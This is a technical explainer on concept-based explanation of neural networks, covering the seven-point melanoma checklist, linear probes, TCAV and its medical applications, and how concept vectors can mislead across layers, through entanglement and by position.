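# Concept-Based Explanation in Medicine and Science, and Its Use on AI Systems

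## What a concept-based explanation is

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output in terms that people in a field already use. For a medical image classifier, it gives a phrase such as "blue-white veil" or "spiculated margin", which a dermatologist or a radiologist might write in a report, whereas many other explanations mark the pixels that mattered. Computer vision researchers developed the early concept-based methods from about 2017. Medical imaging groups adopted them within a few years, and biologists and researchers who study language models now use related methods.

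The word "concept" is used loosely. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), quotes a definition under which a concept can be "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object ...". For most purposes, a concept is a property that people can name or learn to recognise, and that an input may or may not have.

### A melanoma and a checklist

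A skin lesion from *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection* (Mihulecea, Iancu and colleagues, 2023) can serve as an example. The researchers examined images of 200 pigmented lesions from patients in Sibiu, Romania. They used dermoscopy, in which a doctor views the skin through a lighted magnifier that shows structures the naked eye misses. Histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, confirmed that ten of the lesions were melanomas. One of these, a superficial spreading melanoma, had the highest score of the 200 on the seven-point checklist.

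*Epiluminescence microscopy for the diagnosis of doubtful melanocytic skin lesions* (Argenziano, Fabbrocini and colleagues, 1998) proposed that checklist as a simpler substitute for judging a lesion's whole pattern. The doctor looks for seven criteria, gives two points for each major one and one point for each minor one, and diagnoses melanoma if the total is 3 or more. The Sibiu lesion scored 8 out of 10.

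| Criterion | What the doctor sees | Points | Sibiu melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | A grid of pigmented lines, uneven in colour, thickness and spacing | 2 | present |
| Blue-white veil | A structureless blue patch under a whitish haze | 2 | present |
| Atypical vascular pattern | Irregular dotted or line-shaped blood vessels | 2 | absent |
| Irregular streaks or pseudopods | Dark projections, unevenly spaced along the edge | 1 | present |
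| Irregular dots or globules | Round dark spots of varying size, unevenly spread | 1 | present |
| Irregular pigmentation | A dark area away from the centre, with no regular shape | 1 | present |
| Regression structures | Scar-like white areas or fine grey-blue dots | 1 | present |

The checklist aids diagnosis but does not define melanoma. Two of the ten Sibiu melanomas scored only 2, and 21 of the 190 nevi (benign moles) scored 3 or 4. *Bulk Production Augmentation Towards Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis* (2021) cites a test in which 40 experts using the list correctly identified 75.0% of the melanomas and 76.2% of the benign lesions.

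### From image to activation to answer

Suppose someone feeds the photograph of this melanoma to a network trained to tell melanomas from nevi. The photograph enters as a grid of numbers, one or more per pixel. The first layer computes many weighted sums of those numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The list of numbers that one layer produces for one input is that layer's activation. The last layer turns the final activation into a score for each diagnosis. Training adjusts the weights, over thousands of images, until the scores fit the known diagnoses. The trainers supply only the diagnosis of each image, so the phrase "blue-white veil" appears nowhere in the process.

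An activation of *n* numbers is also a point in *n*-dimensional space, which makes concept methods possible. In a toy layer with two numbers, two lesions with a veil might produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two without a veil might produce (1, 3) and (3, 5). Neither number alone separates the pairs, because a 3 in either position occurs once with a veil and once without. Subtracting the second number from the first does separate them, giving +2 for both lesions with a veil and −2 for both without. The veil therefore corresponds to the direction (1, −1) in this space, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the stronger the sign of a veil.

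Real layers hold thousands of numbers, so researchers use an algorithm to find the direction. They collect images with and without the veil (the probe dataset), record the activation *a* for each, and train a linear classifier, or probe, to tell the two groups apart. The probe predicts "veil" whenever *w·a + b* is above zero, where *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and *b* is a constant. The points where the sum equals zero form a flat boundary between the two groups. The concept vector is the direction of *w*, which points straight across this boundary toward the veil side.

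A flat boundary works partly because the last step in most classifiers is also a weighted sum. Training therefore favours activations in which melanomas and nevi lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, and a property that helps to tell them apart tends to be encoded as a direction too. But a network could instead encode the veil along a curve or in several scattered clusters, and a linear probe would then miss it.

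A probe can also succeed even if the network hasn't learned the concept. With thousands of numbers per image and a few hundred images, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of its training examples, including a random one. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) looked for dermoscopic concepts in an existing skin-lesion network. To guard against this problem, they tested each probe on images held back from its training and compared the results with those of 50 probes trained on random labels. On a collection of 823 melanomas and nevi, every concept probe beat the random ones. On a second collection of 200 lesions, many concept probes did little better than the random ones. Lucieri and colleagues attributed this to the shortage of positive examples, since only 36 of the lesions had a veil, for instance. That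 explanation is plausible, and it means that a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks the concept.

### What a heat map leaves out

The usual way to explain an image classifier is a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the picture that most affected the output. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods, measures how strongly a score, for example the score for "melanoma", depends on each region of the last layer that still keeps the layout of the image. It then stretches the result over the photograph. The resolution is coarse. The review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* notes that on skin lesions, Grad-CAM may mark broad regions where a doctor would want a precise structure.

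If the heat map for the Sibiu melanoma highlights the middle of the lesion, the highlighted area contains the veil, the regression structures and some of the irregular dots. The map shows where the evidence was, but it would look much the same whether the veil, the dots or simply the darkness of the skin raised the score. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) call this the interpretability gap. They warn that a dermatologist who finds a genuine sign of melanoma in the highlighted area will assume that the network relied on it, though nothing in the map supports the assumption. If a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark lies in the same area, the dermatologist cannot tell whether the diagnosis is based on the disease or on the ruler or ink.

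Heat maps can also fail to show location correctly. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), a review for radiologists, describes an experiment in which researchers progressively replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. Several popular methods still produced similar maps, which suggests that the maps followed edges and textures and depended little on what the network had learned. In a mammography test also reported in the review, the hottest point of the map fell inside the lesion outlined by experts in 41% of cases for Grad-CAM, and in 30% and 35% for two related methods.

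A concept explanation of the same output might read, "This is melanoma, mainly because of a blue-white veil and an atypical pigment network. The irregular dots added a little, and the regression structures made no difference." A dermatologist can dispute each part of this explanation. Chanda and colleagues built a system whose explanations come close to this form. It lists the signs it has detected, in phrases such as "thick reticular or branched lines", and outlines each one on the photograph.

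The outlines matter because a concept alone does not specify a location in the image. A heat map is still the quicker way to notice that a network depends on something outside the lesion. A list of concepts also covers only what somebody thought to include. If the network relies on the ruler and nobody supplied "ruler" as a concept, an explanation based on the checklist will not reveal it.

### Testing, building and discovering

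Researchers use concepts in three ways. The least intrusive is to test a finished model for a concept that an expert has named. In the melanoma example, researchers find the direction for "veil", move the activation slightly along it and check whether the melanoma score rises. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) does this for a whole class of images and reports the share for which the score rises. This share describes how the model generally behaves and cannot explain a single patient's result. Chanda and colleagues therefore consider such analyses well suited to checking a network's quality, but not to helping a doctor judge one lesion.

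Testing doesn't change the network, and a separate procedure produces the explanation. In *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise the standard worry that such an explanation may not match what the network computed. The alternative is to build a model that must use the concepts, such as a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts whether each named concept is present and then computes its diagnosis from those predictions. The seven-point checklist already works this way, except that a doctor judges which signs are present, and the score is computed with fixed weights of 2 and 1. Training a model like this requires images labeled with the concepts. Chanda and colleagues had 14 dermatologists annotate 3,611 images to train their system, which diagnoses melanoma when it detects at least two signs of it.

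Both approaches need someone to supply the concepts in advance. Discovery methods instead look for recurring patterns in the activations, which people then name if they can. One early method cuts images into segments and groups those that produce similar activations. More recent sparse autoencoders rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Lucieri and colleagues judged the segment method unsuitable for skin images because a veil, a pigment network and dots can occupy the same patch, where segmentation cannot separate them. They still wanted some form of discovery, since a pattern that nobody had named might be new medical knowledge or an unsuspected bias in the neural network.

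### Why medicine and biology came early

In much of medicine, a committee has already decided which concepts to use, whereas someone explaining a photograph of a street has to choose them. BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's system for breast imaging, sets the terms for the shape and margin of a mass and the categories for the final assessment. The Kellgren-Lawrence scale grades knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 based on bony spurs, narrowing of the joint space and related signs on an X-ray. In biology, the Gene Ontology lists thousands of terms for what genes do, such as "DNA repair", and curators record which genes belong under each. The dermoscopic definitions that Lucieri and colleagues used came from a consensus conference of the International Dermoscopy Society.

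These fields also have experts who can label examples with the field's terms. For *Dermoscopy of early melanomas*, 106 dermatologists from 14 European countries, each with more than five years' experience of dermoscopy, recorded whether each of 11 features was present, without knowing the microscope results. Such labelling produces the images needed for a probe, one set with a concept and one set without it.

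Clinicians who agree on a set of terms may still disagree about which ones apply to a particular case. Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap between the features that pairs of clinicians picked for the same lesion, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical choices), and the average was 0.28. Probes trained on different experts' labels may therefore learn rather different versions of "irregular streaks". In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) attribute the slow uptake of concept methods in pathology to this disagreement and the cost of expert labels.

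Medicine and biology can add a check that depends on neither the network nor the labeller's visual judgement. A surgeon can remove the lesion for a pathologist to examine, and a biologist can disable a gene and see whether the cell still repairs its DNA. These checks are slow and sometimes ambiguous, but they can show that a claim made in the field's own terms is wrong.

### Represented, used, true

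"The model found a blue-white veil" can mean three things, and each calls for different evidence.

It can mean that the network *represents* the veil, which is to say that its activations differ systematically between lesions with and without a veil. A probe that does well on held-out images, and clearly better than a random baseline, supports only this claim, because a network may carry a great deal of information that never affects its answer. For example, a probe might detect hairs from the activation of the Sibiu melanoma even if hairs have no bearing on the score.

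It can mean that the network *uses* the veil, so that the melanoma score would change if the veil's representation changed. To show this, researchers have to intervene on the model, or at least calculate how the score responds to a small change along the concept vector. Lucieri and colleagues measured the two separately, using probe accuracy for the concept's presence in the network and TCAV scores for its influence on the diagnosis.

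And it can mean that the claim is *true* of the patient: the lesion has a veil, and the veil is a sign of melanoma. Examining the network cannot settle that. Suppose the direction that researchers labelled "veil" also responds to blue surgical ink. On a lesion marked with that ink, the network would represent something and use it even if there were no veil. Durak and colleagues describe a documented case of a related failure. Networks that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays relied on the drains that doctors insert to treat it. The drain is in the picture and the network uses it, but a patient whose lung has just collapsed does not have one yet.

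Innani and colleagues make much the same distinction for pathology, between whether changing a feature changes the model's prediction and whether the explanation fits established medical knowledge. They hold that a model can pass either test while failing the other.

The Sibiu melanoma shows that a correctly named concept can still lead to a wrong conclusion, even when no network is involved. The lesion contained blue, which dermatologists associate with pigment deep in the skin. Mihulecea and colleagues would have estimated the tumour's thickness at more than 4 mm from its colour and at 2 mm or less from its structures. Under the microscope it measured 0.5 mm.

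## Testing a trained model for a named medical finding

A probe can show that a network represents a blue-white veil, but not whether the veil affects the diagnosis. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, the best-known test for such an effect. The test requires example images and access to the network's internal numbers, but the concept need not be one of the labels the network learned.

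### The calculation

TCAV starts with a concept vector *v*. The researcher gets *v* from a probe on one layer's activations, as described above, and scales it to length 1. The examples without the concept are usually random images. The probe dataset can be small; Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept in one test.

The remaining steps use images of the class under study, for example all the melanomas in a collection. For each image *x*, the researcher calculates the gradient of the melanoma score with respect to the layer's activation. The gradient is a list as long as the activation, and each entry gives the rate at which the score would rise if the matching entry of the activation went up slightly. Multiplying the gradient and the concept vector entry by entry and adding up the products gives the sensitivity of the score to the concept:

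*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *f*(*x*) is the activation, and *h* is the part of the network that turns it into the class score. A small step toward "veil" raises the image's melanoma score if *S* is positive and lowers it if *S* is negative. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which *S* is positive.

Take an invented layer with only two numbers, a concept vector *v* = (0.6, 0.8) for "veil", and five melanomas:

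| Melanoma | Gradient | Calculation | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |
| D | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 | −0.5 |
| E | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 + 0.08 | 0.2 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5, or 0.6.

The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each *S*. If the value for melanoma D were −5 instead of −0.5, the average sensitivity would fall from 0.18 to −0.72, and the veil would on balance count against melanoma, but the TCAV score would still be 0.6. A score of 0.95 therefore means that the concept pushes in the same direction for nearly every image in the class, though the push may be strong or barely measurable. A concept that scores 0.95 isn't necessarily more important to the network than one that scores 0.8.

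### Random directions and a case with a known answer

A meaningless vector can produce a plausible score. In the example above, the direction (1, 0), which stands for no concept, also gives three positive sensitivities out of five. Kim and colleagues therefore train the concept vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images, and calculate a TCAV score for each run. A meaningless direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so such directions should score 0.5 on average. The researchers then use a t-test to check whether the concept's mean score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it doesn't. On a network that recognises zebras, this test removed a layer at which "dotted" had scored high. At the layers that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important of the textures.

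Passing the test shows that a score is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is right. To check the scores against a known answer, Kim and colleagues collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and printed a caption on each. They trained four networks, replacing a different share of the captions with random words for each. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do worse. For cabs, all four networks relied on the picture. For cucumbers, the networks relied sometimes on the caption and sometimes on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely followed these differences.

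Fifty online workers then looked at heat maps from two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This is good evidence that TCAV answers this question better than heat maps do. But it is an easy case, because a printed word and a photographed cab have little in common, whereas the signs of a disease tend to occur together and in the same place.

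### An eye-disease model that disagreed with doctors

The paper's medical test concerned diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors grade the disease from photographs of the back of the eye, from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (most advanced). They look for signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessels, and scars from earlier laser treatment. Kim and colleagues tested how sensitive an existing grading network was to these signs and discussed the results with a medical expert. Because the signs resemble one another, the researchers trained the vector for each sign against images of the other signs. They call this method relative TCAV.

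At level 4, the signs that doctors associate with advanced disease scored high, and a sign with no diagnostic value scored low. At level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as a doctor would expect. But another category of aneurysm also scored fairly high, although doctors regard it as a sign of level 2 and it appears more often in photographs of that level. The network was also known for a related error, often grading mild cases as moderate. The expert said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1.

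The TCAV score is only weak evidence that the aneurysms caused the error. A high score at level 1 means that the aneurysms raise the network's score for level 1, which on its own would favour the opposite mistake, grading moderate cases as mild. To push mild cases up to level 2, the aneurysms would have to raise the level-2 score by more, and TCAV cannot show this because it counts how often a concept raises a score, not by how much. Kim and colleagues also did not test whether reducing the network's sensitivity to the aneurysms would remove the errors. The expert did gain a specific hypothesis about a known fault, in terms she could judge.

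### Findings that come in degrees

TCAV treats a concept as present or absent, which suits a laser scar. It suits the size of a cell nucleus less well. Pathologists who grade breast cancer by the Nottingham system give higher grades to larger nuclei, and no natural boundary separates large from small. For such findings, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) proposed an alternative in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*. They measure the property in each example image, and in place of a classifier they fit a linear regression. If *c*ⱼ is the average nuclear area in image *j* and *a*ⱼ is the activation for that image, they choose the vector *v* that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

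minimise Σⱼ (*c*ⱼ − *v* · *a*ⱼ)²

The resulting vector, *v*, points toward activations of images with larger nuclei. The output's sensitivity is again the gradient multiplied by *v*, and it shows whether the tumour score rises or falls as the nuclei grow.

Graziani and colleagues also replaced the count of positive signs with a score that takes size into account:

*Br* = *R*² × (mean of *S* ÷ standard deviation of *S*)

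The first factor, *R*², is the share of the variation in the measured property that the regression accounts for, so a badly fitting vector gets a score near zero. The second factor is large if the sensitivities are similar across images and small if they vary widely. The five sensitivities in the invented example have a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so with an *R*² of 0.5 the score would be about 0.19. The researchers then divide all the scores by the largest one, which puts them between −1 and 1, with the sign showing the direction of the effect. *Br* doesn't measure absolute strength, because multiplying every sensitivity by ten would leave it unchanged.

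They tried the method on a network they had trained to tell tumour from normal tissue in small patches of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients. The network classified 92% of patches correctly. The concepts came from 300 patches of breast tissue with every nucleus already outlined. For each patch, they calculated the average area of the nuclei, two measures of their shape and three of their texture.

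Nuclear area had a significantly different effect from a random direction, but texture mattered more. The strongest result was for "correlation", which is high if neighbouring pixels in a nucleus have predictably related shades. It had a *Br* of −1 and a TCAV score of 0.1, so higher correlation lowered the tumour score in about nine out of ten patches. "Contrast", the difference in shade between neighbouring pixels, had the opposite effect, with a *Br* of 0.25 and a TCAV score of 0.75. Graziani and colleagues connect this to the Nottingham system, in which abnormally dark nuclei are a warning sign.

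The Euler coefficient, one of the shape measures, shows why the score should include the quality of the fit. Its regression was so unstable that the vector may have been a random direction. It was still significant with plain TCAV scores (*p* = 0.01), but clearly not with *Br* (*p* = 1.0). The *R*² values also warrant some caution, because the paper mentions no held-out patches to rule out a chance fit.

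### Choosing concepts and controls

TCAV results depend heavily on which concepts the researchers include and what they compare them with. A breast cancer study from Google Health is a carefully designed example. Treatment for breast cancer depends on three proteins in the tumour cells: the oestrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) and HER2. Laboratories normally detect each with a separate stain. Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021), in *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, trained one network per protein to predict the result from the routine stain, which shows tissue structure but not the proteins. Certain tissue patterns are known to go with certain results, and the researchers wanted to know whether the networks had learned these associations.

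After discussions with specialist breast pathologists, they settled on six concepts:

- high-grade carcinoma, in which the cells look very abnormal
- low-grade carcinoma, in which they look closer to normal
- invasive lobular carcinoma, whose cells often spread in single file
- ductal carcinoma in situ, which is still confined to the milk ducts
- desmoplasia, a scar-like change in the tissue around the tumour
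- tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes, which are immune cells that have moved into the tumour

The researchers took at least 100 image patches for each concept from regions that pathologists had marked. They measured the sensitivities on another 500 patches, which came from tumour regions known to be positive or negative for the protein. For contrast, they drew ten random sets of 500 patches from all the tissue on the slides. They trained 20 classifiers on different samples of concept and random patches to get a confidence interval for each TCAV score. They calculated every score for both the "positive" and "negative" outputs of the network to see which one the concept was more strongly associated with.

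Most of the associations matched what pathologists already knew. The low-grade concept was associated with ER-positive predictions and the immune-cell concept with ER-negative ones. For PR, the low-grade, lobular, in situ and desmoplasia concepts favoured a positive prediction, and the high-grade concept favoured a negative one. For HER2, the low-grade and lobular carcinoma concepts favoured a negative prediction. Heat maps gave some independent support. On patches with positive ER and PR predictions, pathologists found that the maps highlighted low-grade tumour and cells arranged in lines.

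The HER2 result is weaker evidence than the others because its network is less accurate, and a concept test describes what a network responds to whether or not it predicts well. Gamble and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On whole slides, the AUC was 0.86 for ER, 0.75 for PR and only 0.60 for HER2, where guessing would give 0.5.

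A separate analysis in the study, done without TCAV, found an association that looked wrong. The researchers sorted the patches into 25 groups of similar appearance, and five pathologists described each group without knowing the predictions. One group contained mucinous tumours, which produce pools of mucus. The networks mostly predicted that these tumours were negative for ER and PR, whereas earlier studies had found most of them to be positive. Gamble and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such tumours. TCAV could not have revealed the problem because none of the six concepts covered mucus.

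High scores are harder to interpret when every concept on the list ought to matter, as a heart study shows. In *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) examined software that uses a ten-second electrocardiogram to detect a weak left ventricle, defined as one that pumps out 40% or less of its blood per beat. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software. They tested it on 681 patients from one Korean hospital, 98 of whom had the condition, and it reached an AUC of 0.971.

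For the concept test, they took labelled electrocardiograms from a public collection and formed nine concepts, all of them known warning signs of a weak heart. They ran TCAV at four successive stages of the network and compared the concepts with random recordings that lacked these signs. Six of the concepts had their highest scores at the first stage:

| Concept | What it is | TCAV score, first stage |
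|---|---|---|
| Left bundle branch block | Delayed electrical signal to the left ventricle | 0.984 |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | Abnormal rhythm of the upper chambers | 0.974 |
| Abnormal T wave | Change in the wave that marks electrical recovery | 0.964 |
| Abnormal Q wave | Often a trace of an earlier heart attack | 0.926 |
| Prolonged QT | Slow electrical recovery | 0.922 |
| Left axis deviation | Shifted overall direction of the signal | 0.816 |

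Lee and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on well-established signs, and they describe the TCAV score of 0.984 for left bundle branch block as a strong influence. The influence is consistent, since a step toward the block raised the predicted risk in about 98% of cases, but TCAV scores don't measure strength. The comparison with random recordings gives their conclusion some support, at least at the first and last stages, where all nine concepts had much more importance than the random recordings. But the list includes no named finding that a sound model should ignore, such as a sign of an unrelated condition. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the model responds to these nine signs in particular or to almost any visible abnormality.

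Lee and colleagues also suggest that future software could turn concepts into short labels for the doctor, such as "features suggestive of LBBB" (left bundle branch block). They plan to add other methods, such as Grad-CAM, to explain individual results.

### Concepts that unfold over time

In a hospital record, a concept such as "infection" shows up as a change in many measurements over hours or days. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) adapted TCAV to such data in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*. They worked with recurrent networks, which process a record step by step and carry an internal memory forward, producing a new activation for every hour of a patient's stay.

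They first compared three ways to represent the concept with these activations: the activation at the end of a chosen time window, the activations at every step in the window, and the difference between the activations at the end and the start. Vectors trained on every step worked best at other points in the record. They then calculated two quantities for each hour. The first, how far the activation has moved in the direction of the concept over a set period such as the past 24 hours, indicates whether the concept is appearing in the patient. The second, the usual sensitivity *S*, indicates whether the concept affects the prediction.

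Nobody can check these quantities on real records, because nobody knows what the network has learned. Mincu and colleagues therefore generated 10,000 artificial records with ten measurements each. The first concept was a regular wave that could appear partway through a record in five of the measurements, and the second was a wave in the other five. Each concept determined one of two outcomes. After training, the prediction for each outcome was sensitive to the concept that determined it and almost completely insensitive to the other. The method thus gave the right answer on a simple problem with two cleanly separated concepts.

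They next trained a network on the records of more than 47,000 adults from an intensive-care database called MIMIC-III. It predicts whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and its AUC was 0.798. They defined four concepts by rules for selecting patients:

| Concept | Patients with the concept | Patients for contrast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Normal kidneys, then injury | No injury | Clearly represented, raises the predicted risk |
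| NSAIDs | Injury after one of these painkillers, which can harm the kidneys | Injury without the drug | Represented, small effect |
| Antibiotics (a stand-in for serious infection) | Injury after an antibiotic | Injury without the drug | Represented (probe accuracy 61–65%), affects the predicted risk |
| Sex | Women with injury | Men with injury | Probe no better than chance |

To get a baseline, the researchers shuffled the patients' labels and retrained the probes 1,000 times. They also matched the two groups of patients on age, length of stay and other characteristics, so that a probe could not succeed just by telling older patients from younger ones.

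The kidney-injury concept was a deliberate check on the method, since the network's task is to predict kidney injury. The results for the drug concepts are less certain. The researchers did not know whether the painkillers had caused any of the injuries, and shortly before an injury, the painkiller concept seemed about as present in patients who had not taken painkillers as in those who had. For one patient given antibiotics, the network's activation moved toward the "antibiotics" concept long afterward, shortly before the kidney injury. Mincu and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captures a course of illness and not just use of the drug. The vector may also partly track the approaching kidney failure, which would make its name misleading.

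Earlier work had found that a similar model performed worse for women, so Mincu and colleagues tested whether this network distinguished women from men, although sex was not among its inputs. The probe's accuracy was between 47% and 59%, which did not differ significantly from chance (*p* = 0.19). They point out that the network may still depend on sex. The patients may have been too varied for a probe to find the pattern, or the relevant differences may have fallen outside the time window. A TCAV test can therefore give evidence that a network depends on something it should not, but a negative result cannot rule this out.

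### How widely researchers use the method

Concept tests remain far less common than heat maps. In *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2020), Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan found that most studies in the field used methods that score each pixel or input, and only a few used any other approach. They attributed this to convenience, since ready-made software can apply these methods to almost any network. TCAV also needs a set of examples for each concept, although newer methods can derive concept vectors from text.

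The situation had changed only slightly by 2026. Innani and colleagues, whose pathology review covers more than 100 studies, describe TCAV as "emerging" and "largely research-focused", and they find that researchers still use explanation methods mainly to produce visualisations. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) selected about 409 brain imaging studies for *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* and gave concept-based explanation its own category, which an earlier large review of the field had left out. They also note that medical imaging researchers more often explain single predictions than the behaviour of a whole model. TCAV does not suit that preference, because its score describes a class rather than a single prediction.

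Regulators give developers little reason to do more. According to Innani and colleagues, US and European medical device rules do not specify what evidence about a model's explanations would be sufficient. A panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology classed explainability as recommended for AI-based biomarkers, and performance and generalisability as essential.

The pathology review recommends that anyone who does use TCAV test several layers, hold back concept examples from different hospitals and scanners, and include negative-control concepts, which are findings that should not influence the model's answer. Of the medical studies described here, only the retinopathy test reported a score for a named negative-control finding.

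## Why a concept test can mislead, and how to check it

A TCAV score measures how a network responds to a direction, and the name researchers give that direction may be wrong or incomplete. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied three properties of concept vectors that can make the score misleading. Vectors for one concept can have different effects in different layers, vectors for associated concepts can overlap, and a vector can depend on where in the image the concept appeared. Nicolson's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (2024), gives further details of the experiments.

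To recognise a misleading score, the researchers needed a network whose correct scores they already knew, so they generated an artificial dataset called Elements. Each image contains four simple objects that vary in colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", and an image belongs to a class if it contains a matching object. Because every combination has its own class, a network needs to use colour, shape and texture correctly to reach high accuracy. The standard network reached 99.98% on images held back from training, so for striped triangles, "stripes" and "triangle" should raise the score and no other concept should.

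### One concept in different layers

Let *f* be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer, and let *a* be the activation at the earlier one. A concept vector *u* in the earlier layer and a vector *v* in the later layer are consistent if, for every input,

*f*(*a* + *u*) = *f*(*a*) + *v*

In other words, a step along *u* must have the same effect on the rest of the network as a step along *v*. The non-linear functions between layers prevent this. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a single number and a step of 2:

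| Starting value | After the step | ReLU output before and after | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 → 5 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 |
| −5 | −3 | 0 → 0 | 0 |

The same step produces three different changes, so no single *v* can match the step for all inputs. Nicolson and colleagues also prove more generally that, for a smooth function *f*, a consistent pair exists only if *f* is a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly with every step of *u*. A real network is very unlikely to have this form.

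They tested this on ResNet-50, a widely used image network trained on everyday photographs. Even when they adjusted the later layer's "striped" vector to match the earlier layer's, a mismatch remained. Without this adjustment, the "striped" vectors still matched each other better than random vectors did, so they had something in common. The researchers suspect that vectors in different layers capture different parts of a concept. When they generated pictures to fit the "car" vectors, the pictures showed box-like shapes for earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars for later ones.

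TCAV scores can therefore contradict each other. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" raised the class score at one layer and lowered it at the next, although the shape probes were more than 93% accurate at both. A researcher who tested only one layer could have reported either result. To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues measured the agreement between layers:

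agreement = |2 × (share of layers where the concept scores above random vectors) − 1|

The result is 1 if all layers point the same way and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of concepts and classes in ResNet-50. But 23% of the Elements results and 14% of the ResNet-50 results were 0.5 or lower, so in those cases at least a quarter of the layers pointed the opposite way from the rest.

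If no non-linear function follows a layer, as can happen with a network's last layers, the gradient is the same for every image, so the TCAV score of a single vector must be exactly 0 or 1. A perfect score at such a layer doesn't show how consistent the concept's effect is.

### Vectors that overlap

A vector for "red" is entangled with "triangle" if images with triangles have activations further along it than images without triangles. This happens when the two concepts occur together in the data, because a direction that separates red objects from the rest then also tends to separate triangles from other shapes.

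Researchers can measure the overlap by cosine similarity. For two vectors of length 1, they multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the products. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements, with an increasingly strong association between red and triangle:

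| Rule in the training images | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
|---|---|
| All combinations are equally likely | No positive association |
| Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have other colours | Small and positive |
| All red objects are triangles, and all triangles are red | Almost as high as between two vectors for the same concept |

Even the small overlap in the middle version affected the TCAV scores. With the unaltered data, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores for the class "striped triangles" across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" also had a high score, although the class is not defined by colour.

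Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the network used red, since it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This isn't conclusive, because every red object in that version is a triangle, so a network could treat red as evidence of a triangle without making a mistake. The TCAV score alone can't settle the question, but showing the network a striped red square, which never occurs in its training data, would help.

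Overlap can also be negative. An object in Elements has only one colour, and the vectors for different colours pointed partly away from each other. The "red" vector therefore also meant "not green" and "not blue".

### Vectors tied to a position

A concept vector is spatially dependent if activations lie further along it when the concept is in one part of the image than in another. Convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, keep the picture's layout in most layers, so an activation is a grid with many numbers at each position. Kim and colleagues flatten this grid into one list before they train the probe, so each position gets its own weights.

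Suppose a layer has only two numbers, one for stripes on the left and one for stripes on the right. If all the striped probe images have their stripes on the left, they produce the activation (1, 0), while images without stripes produce (0, 0). The concept vector is then (1, 0). A class that depends on stripes on the right might have the gradient (0, 1), so its sensitivity to "stripes" would be 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The test would show no effect, even though the class depends on stripes.

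To detect this problem, Nicolson and colleagues reshape the vector back into a grid and plot the length of the part at each position, which they call its spatial norm. An even plot suggests that position doesn't matter, and a bright patch shows which part of the image dominates the TCAV score. A single vector often has an uneven plot by chance, so they average the plots over many training runs.

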